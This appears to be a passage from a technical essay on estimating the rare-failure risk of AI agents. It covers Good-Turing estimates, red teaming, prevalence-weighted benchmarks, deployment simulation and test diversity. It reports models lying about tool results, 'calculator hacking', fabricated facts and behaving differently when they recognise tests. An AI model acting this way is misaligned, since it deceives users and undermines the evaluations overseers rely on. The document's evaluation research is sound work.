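Good-Turing assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make further inputs. Böhme knew this, and found in experiments on six programs that the estimates still worked reasonably well. But the libjpeg-turbo run gives reason for caution. Chao's formula is supposed to estimate a lower bound on the total number of paths, yet it gave about 6,400 after 12 hours and only 5,408 after a week, when AFL had found 5,392.

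Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) made a larger correction. It found that the ordinary estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk when the search adapts. A tester who stops when the estimated risk reaches the target might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low. This happens because the chance of finding any particular error rises as the search collects better starting inputs, whereas *f*₁/*n* averages over the whole run, including its unproductive beginning. Altered copies of a successful input also tend to follow the same path, so a path seen once is soon seen many times. That lowers *f*₁ even if new discoveries are as likely as before.

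Corrections for this exist, but so far none is accurate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested three on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. Another, which keeps a separate estimate for each starting input, was typically about 70 times too high. Their own improved version was still about 33 times too high. For a safety decision, an overestimate is better than an underestimate because it wastes testing time but doesn't give false assurance.

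Lee and Böhme also correct an error that arises even when testing is not adaptive, if one test reveals many linked types at once. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier run had reached, and the number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The ratio *f*₁/*n* becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such block, and the three such runs give an estimate of 3%. On real programs with non-adaptive fuzzing, this reduced the median error to a fifth.

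The refund agent has a similar problem if its stale data come from day-long outages. A month of logs will then contain either no conversations with stale data or thousands of them. Hardly any type involving stale data will occur exactly once, so *f*₁ does not indicate that such types are missing. The shop would do better to treat each day as one observation and calculate the share of days that contain a type seen on no other day.

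Estimates of the total number of types have also been unreliable. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which such estimates were systematically too low. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by the same group, describes them as unstable and often too high. One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of types seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, by which time the adaptation should have little effect. The first paper sets out a plan to test this remedy on generated programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

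### Red teaming and language-model failures

A red team adapts too, because people who find a working jailbreak will try variations on it. Suppose a team records 200 successful attacks, and 12 kinds of attack occur only once. If the attacks were independent, about 6% (12/200) of this team's next successes would be of a new kind. Because the team adapts, that estimate could be far too low. Even a correct figure would apply only to this team, since the attacks weren't sampled from deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), what a red team finds depends on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, and finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low.

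One way to keep the statistics valid is to adapt the choice of source but keep each source fixed. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) analyses a search that draws from several sources, each with an unchanging distribution. The search uses a separate Good-Turing estimate for each source to decide which to draw from next. A red team could do this with several fixed programs that write attacks. The draws from each program would remain independent even as the team moved its budget towards whichever still seemed likely to produce something new.

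Nobody seems to have measured yet how the number of known types of language-model failure grows as more failures are examined. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one field of use, the number of named types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined. It presents this as a postulate, because existing lists of failure types report only a final count. If growth did follow the logarithm, every doubling of the sample would add about the same number of new types, and the list would never be finished.

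Researchers have applied the Good-Turing estimate to language models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses it to reason about facts missing from a model's training data, which the model can only guess at if it answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, study the models' outputs. They asked nine models for the names of theorems, 20 at a time and 30,000 times, then removed invented ones and merged different names for the same theorem. They used a smoothed version of Good-Turing to predict how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702), but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total (1,189 to 1,064).

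A tester could use the same procedure on failures, with a grader to confirm each one and a rule for merging similar ones. But extrapolating to 100 times the sample is risky. For DeepSeek-V3, the study estimates a total of 241 theorems. When it also counts lemmas, laws and other named results, the estimated total falls to 203, which is impossible because the wider category includes all the theorems. It is much safer to estimate the chance that the next failure is new than the number of failure types that exist.

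### How finely to divide the types

All of these estimates depend on which conversations count as the same type. If the shop treats all refund requests as one type, no type occurs exactly once in its 1,000 conversations, and the estimated unseen mass is zero. If it instead treats each exact wording as a type, almost every conversation in the same logs is unique, and the estimate is close to 100%.

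Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, provide a striking example. They extend unseen mass to types that occur too rarely in the data to support reliable performance. If *N*ₙ(*x*) is the number of times state *x* occurs in a sample of *n*, the blind-spot mass at threshold τ is

$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x)<\tau\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if the state occurs fewer than τ times and 0 otherwise. With τ = 1, the whole expression is the unseen mass.

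Pal and colleagues calculated how much of the probability mass was in states with fewer than five examples for two very different data sets. One holds recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors, which a small model uses to recognise activities such as walking or falling. The other holds 275 hospital admissions, with the four-digit prefix of the main diagnosis code as the state. The figure was 94.9% in both. They conclude that this shortage of examples is a general property of deployed machine learning.

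The matching figures are weak evidence for that, because the 94.9% depends heavily on how finely the team divided the states. The sensor data consist of 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities. If each activity were one state, at most 3% of the recordings could belong to states with fewer than five examples. The team also divided the recordings by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which must have produced roughly 400 states or more to give 94.9%. They chose this fine division to imitate the variety of real use, and it may well be realistic, but their own results on a public data set show how it affects the figure. Adding tilt and then intensity increased the number of states from 14 to 44 to 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time.

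At the hospital, 261 of the 275 admissions (94.9%) had a diagnosis code shared by at most three others. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, so a high percentage was almost inevitable in a sample of 275.

The paper presents blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but it calculated these values with plug-in frequencies, which means that it used each state's observed share *N*ₙ(*x*)/*n* in place of its true share *P*(*x*). A state that never occurs then gets a share of zero, so the unseen mass would come out as zero for any data whatever. At a threshold of five the error is much smaller. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the general Good-Turing formula, in which types seen exactly *k* times have a total share of about (*k* + 1)*f*ₖ₊₁/*n*. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 4 gives

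$$\frac{f_1+2f_2+3f_3+4f_4+5f_5}{n},$$

while the plug-in version stops at 4*f*₄. Only 14 of the hospital admissions had a code that occurred five or more times, so at most two codes can have occurred exactly five times, and the other four admissions would then have no code to belong to. At most one code can therefore have occurred exactly five times. The corrected figure is therefore between 94.9% and 96.7%.

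Pal and colleagues also split a model's accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-B)\times\text{accuracy on supported states}+B\times\text{accuracy on blind states}.$$

They call this a ceiling that coverage imposes on accuracy. The equation is correct for any way of dividing the states, but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly on the blind ones. With *B* = 0.95 and 99% accuracy on the supported states, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 99.95%. Models are trained to handle cases they have rarely or never seen, and they often do so well, so a tester has to measure accuracy on the blind states separately.

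The types work best when passing a test on one conversation is strong evidence about the others of its type. If the shop's types left out whether the agent's instructions conflict, a conversation with stale data and a closed account would usually pass, and the shop would wrongly consider the whole type safe. Adding that factor raises the unseen mass but makes each passed test stronger evidence about its type. The shop should choose its types before it sees the results, and it could publish the estimate at two or three levels of detail. The trend over time is easier to interpret than any single value, as long as the types and sample size stay the same.

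### What a small unseen mass leaves open

Reducing the unseen mass, by any amount, would not remove the refund agent's late-parcel fault. Late parcels are an ordinary type that appears in every sample, and the agent gets them wrong once in 50,000 responses.

The types that remain unseen can also include dangerous ones. Suppose the shop enlarges its sample until the estimated unseen mass is one in a million, which takes at least a million conversations even if only one type occurs exactly once. About ten conversations a day would still be of unseen types. The combination that triggers the forbidden refund could still be among them, since its probability of 1 in 100 million is only a hundredth of the estimated unseen mass.

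The total also doesn't show how common any single unseen type might be. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) uses the example of 58 new cancer cases among young Māori women in New Zealand in 2006. Only 37 of the study's 75 cancer types occurred, but that doesn't make the other 38 unlikely. For one unseen type named in advance, the rule of three puts an upper limit on its probability of 3/*n*, or 0.3% for a sample of 1,000. A limit that holds for all unseen types at once has to be higher. The standard correction gives 1.0% if there are 1,080 types and 3.2% if there are 3.8 trillion. Painsky derives a limit that doesn't depend on the number of types, and it is about 0.8% for 1,000 conversations. The shop's sample therefore can't rule out a single unseen type that occurs nearly 80,000 times a day.

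Unseen mass also does not measure harm. Pal and colleagues define a version that multiplies each state's share by a severity weight, such as an illustrative 1.0 for a fall and 0.2 for walking. This works for listed states, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that nobody has thought of. The weights can easily matter more than the probabilities. A failure that costs $50 and occurs in 1% of conversations adds 50 cents to the average cost of a conversation, while one that costs $10 million and occurs once in a million conversations adds $10.

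## Representativeness: testing on the situations deployment will bring

The random sample of real conversations that the Good-Turing estimate needs is also a representative one, meaning that its test distribution *Q* matches the deployment distribution *P* apart from chance. One measure of the mismatch between *Q* and *P* is the total variation distance,

$$d=\frac12\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scenario in common. Since every *p*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, the failure rate expected in the suite can differ from the rate in deployment by at most *d*.

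A suite can do very well on this measure and contain no rare situations. Suppose the shop samples its real traffic but removes every conversation with stale data, a closed account or conflicting instructions. These make up at most 0.8% of traffic, so *d* is at most 0.008 and the suite's failure rate will be within 0.8 percentage points of the true one. That is accurate enough for common faults, but this suite can never trigger the forbidden refund. Leaving the unusual conversations in hardly helps. If the three conditions are independent, a random sample of a million conversations would contain about five with both stale data and a closed account, and there is a 1% chance that any of them also has conflicting instructions.

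The same sample would be much more likely to reveal the late-parcel fault. If a fifth of customers ask about late parcels, a million conversations include 200,000 such requests. If one in 50,000 of these gets a faulty response, the tester would see about four refunds of ten times the price.

### Weighting benchmark results by prevalence

Benchmark prompts rarely come from a random sample of traffic, but a tester can partly correct for this afterwards. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category of harmful request by the category's share of real traffic:

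$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

In the example, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates come from AIR-Bench and the prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

| Category | Requests refused | Share of traffic | Harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
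| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and the results of the last two rows. Applying the formula to its misprinted rates would give about 150 for violence and 900 for sexual content. The values here follow the paper's appendix, where the formula and the figures agree.)

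On the benchmark, the model fails about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, but after weighting, the gap grows to about a thousandfold.

The formula is the deployment sum *ΣP*(*x*)*p*(*x*) grouped by category. It corrects for how often each category occurs but not for what the requests within a category are like. AIR-Bench's designers rewrote prompts to get past safety training more often, so a model probably fails on them more than on ordinary requests. A conversation can also count as sexual content in WildChat without asking for anything a policy forbids. Both problems would make the 1,150 figure too high. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat has sampling biases, and they don't present the results as precise estimates.

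A weighted figure also depends on who uses the model. In a trial benchmark about the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. They still estimated about 14 times more potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, but it doesn't mean one model is safer than the other.

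The same method can include severity. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright violations for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply 3.65 million requests a year by the 1% share of requests that are relevant, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

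However, the $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which can be much higher because the awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions. If they follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher, and the largest 1% or so of awards account for half of it.

### Replaying real conversations

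A developer with its own logs can test on the traffic itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
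2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Freeze and forecast.** The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind and measures how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. **Check.** After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

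In the notation used so far, the forecast and the quantity it is meant to predict are

$$\text{forecast}=\sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x),\qquad \text{real rate}=\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x).$$

Results in the simulation match those in deployment, apart from sampling error, if people bring the same conversations to the new model as to the old one and the new model behaves in the simulation as it would in use. Testers don't have to guess which requests will cause a failure, and a larger test needs more computing power but no more test writers. The method simulates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

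They evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The conversations came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern deception, such as inventing what a tool returned.

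The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later. The main results use the new forecasts. The model was already in use when the team registered them, but Williams and colleagues report that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

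Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives, one of which was OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts" on which earlier models had failed in real use. This test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted it in seven (54%).

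Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were predictions of no change in failures involving extremism. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. A test built to be difficult therefore missed a kind of failure that occurred in ordinary traffic. When small changes are included, the simulation's lead is narrower, with 20 of 27 directions correct against 16 for the challenging prompts.

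The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. The median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 over 60 pairs of categories and releases. That correlation is high partly because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with the real rates of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

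That leads to the second alternative, which was simply to assume that every rate would stay where it was. A few categories show how differently the two approaches could turn out. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
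| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66), largely because of three categories. It correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but it wrongly forecast that fabricated facts would halve, which cancelled about all of that gain. Its error on calculator hacking then put it behind.

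Williams and colleagues point out that in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation did better than an assumption of no change. But looking only at those categories favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all of them. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change that much. The better argument for the simulation is that assuming no change can never predict an increase.

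Researchers can also use the challenging prompts to forecast the rate itself, based on how test scores related to real rates in earlier releases. The simulation beat that forecast in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). But the team made its last corrections to the data after seeing the outcomes, and the forecasts it had registered before the release gave *p* = 0.13. The simulation is probably the better method, but the evidence is limited because it comes from only one release.

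Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up, is both the simulation's best success and its largest error. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's audit later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so the audit has passed only one test of this kind, on a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, and the predicted rate was 21 times too low.

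Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They conclude that any new kind they missed occurs no more than about once in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would give a much lower limit, about one in 230,000, but it applies only if a single example is enough for detection. The team assumed that the audit needs ten examples to detect a new kind of failure, and that it always succeeds when it has ten. The second assumption is hard to verify for failures that nobody has described.

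### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the simulation is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by running a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 answers the openings of its own real conversations. Let *F* be the forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the simulated rate with GPT-5.4's conversations, and *R* the real rate. Then

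$$\frac{F}{R}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{R}.$$

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The second compares simulation and reality for the same model and traffic, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the simulated environment. The errors from the conversations and the environment can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The estimate for calculator hacking was 21-fold too low, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from ChatGPT's own system, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the problem was one a developer can repair, unlike changes in its users, which it can't prevent.

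By July 2026, OpenAI was using the method routinely. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the environment's median error is 1.2-fold. The card also compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of traffic. If the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out of the ratio. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, but that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI calls both changes statistically significant, but at a threshold that one category in ten would pass by chance.

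The fifth step, checking the forecasts after release, has been harder to keep up. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with what happened.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only its text. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent also reads files, runs commands and sends requests to other systems, and those files and systems will have changed since the original conversation. A developer also can't run an unreleased model on the live systems, because it might do real damage during the replay.

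Williams and colleagues' solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model gets four kinds of help:

- the record of the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can actually run commands
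- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The record of the original session is especially useful for rare events because it preserves accidents, such as a brief service outage. If the refund agent's log contained stale data, the imitated tool would return the same stale data to the new model. This works only while the new model does roughly what the old one did. Once it takes a different path, the imitating model has to generate tool responses without a record to copy.

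To measure realism, the team showed a judge the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time, and with all of it, 49.5%. A judge that could not tell them apart would average 50%.

The judge and the imitating model were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. An average near 50% could also hide errors in unusual situations, which are few among 120,000 sessions. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself gives more direct evidence. The rates of misaligned behaviour were about the same as in the real sessions, although OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the error bars.

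OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulation, using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

### Tests that look like tests

A test suite with the right mix of topics can still be unrepresentative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and in 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises every scenario in the suite as a test, the measured failure rate will be 0.1%. Weighting scenarios by how common they are in deployment cannot correct this, because the agent takes none of them to be real.

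Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different sources are. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning in those conversations for metagaming, or thinking about how somebody oversees or grades its work.

| Source | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
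|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It flagged 5% of real traffic as tests, partly because some users do test the model informally or paste in their homework. The detector should therefore flag about 5% of a representative suite as well.

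The detector's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that the model under test noticed anything or acted differently. The metagaming figures come closer to showing this, and a monitor judged that metagaming reasoning influenced decisions far more in the tests for scheming and reward hacking than in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. The testing organisation Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo drew little evidence from the result, according to a passage of the model's system card that Ivanov quotes.

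Replaying real conversations seems to work well for ordinary chats. However, the measurement used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and it might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style.

The remedy is also of little use for the scheming tests, which give a model an opportunity to sabotage an evaluation or hide its abilities. Such situations hardly ever arise in ChatGPT traffic, so testers have to invent them, and an invented situation is easier for the model to recognise as a test.

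### A public substitute for private logs

Only the developer has the logs, so nobody outside the company can run or check these forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a set of conversations from people who agreed to their release in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had three newer models each answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

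These predictions are more accurate than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, although nobody had seen that behaviour when the conversations took place. An elevenfold margin is small enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but too large to decide whether a model meets a limit on its failure rate.

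The substitute works worst for agents. About two thirds of the WildChat sample consists of conversations with at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agentic work than in the others. That figure must use a different measure of error from their other results, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was only 3.6-fold. But a separate statistical test also found significantly worse predictions for the six, so their errors probably are larger.

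Outside testers also can't see the model's private reasoning, which the graders use to look for deception. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for answers that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled. This is probably because graders can more easily judge whether a model hid its doubts when they can read those doubts in its reasoning.

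Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat results and the Petri scores ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether ordinary chats provide some evidence of how a model behaves in dangerous situations, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as being too compliant. If the second explanation is right, a developer who relies on that overall score learns little about the rare failures Petri was built to find.

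### Situations missing from the logs

Replaying traffic finds only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million conversations. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, and they still consider red teaming and other targeted tests necessary.

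The logs are also incomplete. The study left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that uses OpenAI's models. It also left out coding agents, except in a separate Codex experiment. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* forecasts exclude any conversation with images or other media. Some of the excluded groups could well be riskier, since a person who wants to hide a harmful request has good reason to choose a Temporary Chat. If an excluded 30% of traffic had ten times the failure rate of the included traffic, the overall rate would be 3.7 times the estimate.

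The check after release can't reveal this problem, because Williams and colleagues applied the same exclusions to the real traffic. It also can't reveal a kind of lie that the graders never recognise, because both the forecast and the measured rate will leave it out. Close agreement between the two therefore shows only that the simulation predicts what the graders will flag in the traffic the team can see.

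Use also changes over time. The GPT-5.2 conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast ended on 31 January 2026, and the real traffic used for comparison began on 12 March. Williams and colleagues followed the rates week by week and found that they typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes adjusted a model's instructions during its deployment, so users did not cause all of this variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. But even a shop's logs from the week before Christmas would be a poor guide to the week after, when far more people return presents.

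Known changes of this kind are fairly easy to handle. If the shop expects returns to double, it can give those conversations twice the weight, as in prevalence weighting. It can't do this for requests that have never occurred, because it has no conversations to weight. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses next month, none of its old conversations will show a customer using the new feature, so somebody will have to write those scenarios.

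## Diversity: generating scenarios unlike those already tested

When developers need situations that no log contains, they have to write them, and many now use language models to do so. A model can write thousands of scenarios cheaply. But if the scenarios are very similar, an agent that passes the first few will probably pass the rest, and developers will learn little from the remaining tests.

Diversity is a property of the whole test suite, so the same new conversation can make one suite more diverse and another more repetitive. Testers can measure diversity without the complete list of cases that a coverage figure requires, which is useful when the tests are free text. But they still have to define "different", and the common definitions often give conflicting results.

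### Measuring how much tests differ

The simplest measures compare wording. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and distinct-*n* is the share of *n*-grams that remain after removing repeats:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different }n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of }n\text{-grams}}.$$

Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures, from 0 to 1, how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each of the *m* tests in a suite with all the others and takes the average, so a high value means a repetitive suite:

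$$\text{self-BLEU}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{BLEU}\bigl(x_i,\{x_j: j\neq i\}\bigr).$$

Other measures try to compare meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. With *d* as the distance between two embeddings, the average distance between tests is

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j).$$

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different tests. The tester fills an *m* × *m* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair (1 for identical tests, 0 for tests with nothing in common), finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*m*, and computes

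$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score is 1 if all the tests are identical and *m* if no two have anything in common.

Two sets of three tests for the refund agent show how the measures can conflict. In the first set, the customers write "My parcel arrived broken", "The box came smashed" and "Everything inside is damaged", and the other five factors stay the same, with current data and an open account. In the second set, all three customers write "My parcel arrived broken", but the first test has current data and an open account, the second has stale data, a closed account and conflicting instructions, and the third has a suspended account and a tool that doesn't respond. Suppose the embeddings of any two of the three wordings have a similarity of 0.9.

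| Measure | Three wordings, one situation | One wording, three situations |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 1 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.1 | 0 |
| Vendi score, from embeddings | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Vendi score, from shared factor values | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Failure types found | 0 | 1 |

Every measure of the text rates the first set as more diverse, although only the second triggers the forbidden refund. Embeddings correctly show that the three wordings are nearly the same, but they can't capture a difference that isn't in the customer's message. The Vendi score works with any definition of similarity, and the second set scores higher if the tester defines similarity as the share of the six factors on which two tests agree.

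The number of failure types is closest to what a safety tester wants to know. However, it can be counted only after something has failed, and it depends on how fine the categories are. It also tends to grow with the number of tests, so a fair comparison of two methods needs samples of equal size.

### Why generated tests repeat themselves

A language model that writes one scenario per request draws each one independently from the same distribution. If its most likely plot has a 10% chance, a thousand requests will return that plot about a hundred times. In the theorem experiment by Li, Xin and colleagues, GPT-4o's 30,000 lists contained only 702 different real theorems.

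Methods meant to produce variety can increase repetition. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) sampled 64 responses to each harmful request in a set and measured how much the harmful responses differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling had a distinct-2 diversity score of 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the benchmark. Diverse beam search, an older method that penalises overlapping words while generating several responses together, scored 0.38 to 0.48. Its responses tended to differ in small details of wording. These figures describe answers rather than test scenarios, but a model that writes scenarios samples them in the same way.

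Repetition also reflects the habits of the particular model writing the scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) had several models write political test questions from the same description. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Giving the question-writing model politically charged examples produced charged questions on both sides. A tester who used only one of these models could easily mistake its habits for the natural range of questions on the topic.

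Removing near-duplicates is a common remedy, but it has the same weakness as the measures. If the shop discarded any test whose customer message was too similar to an earlier one, it would delete two of the three situations in the second set above.

### Making tests compete within their own kind

Quality-diversity search maintains variety by comparing each test only with others of its kind:

1. The tester chooses two or more descriptors, such as the type of harm and the style of the request, and lays them out as a grid.
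2. A language model takes a test from one cell and rewrites it to fit another.
3. The system under test responds, and a grader compares the result with that of the test already in the cell.
4. The more effective test keeps the cell, and the search returns to step 2.

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, applied this to harmful prompts, with risk type and attack style as the descriptors. The search keeps the best test in each cell, so it can't fill the suite with variations on one success. This preserves some mediocre tests that an ordinary search would discard once it had enough better ones. But the tests vary only along the chosen descriptors, so a grid of request types and customer moods for the refund agent might never include stale data.

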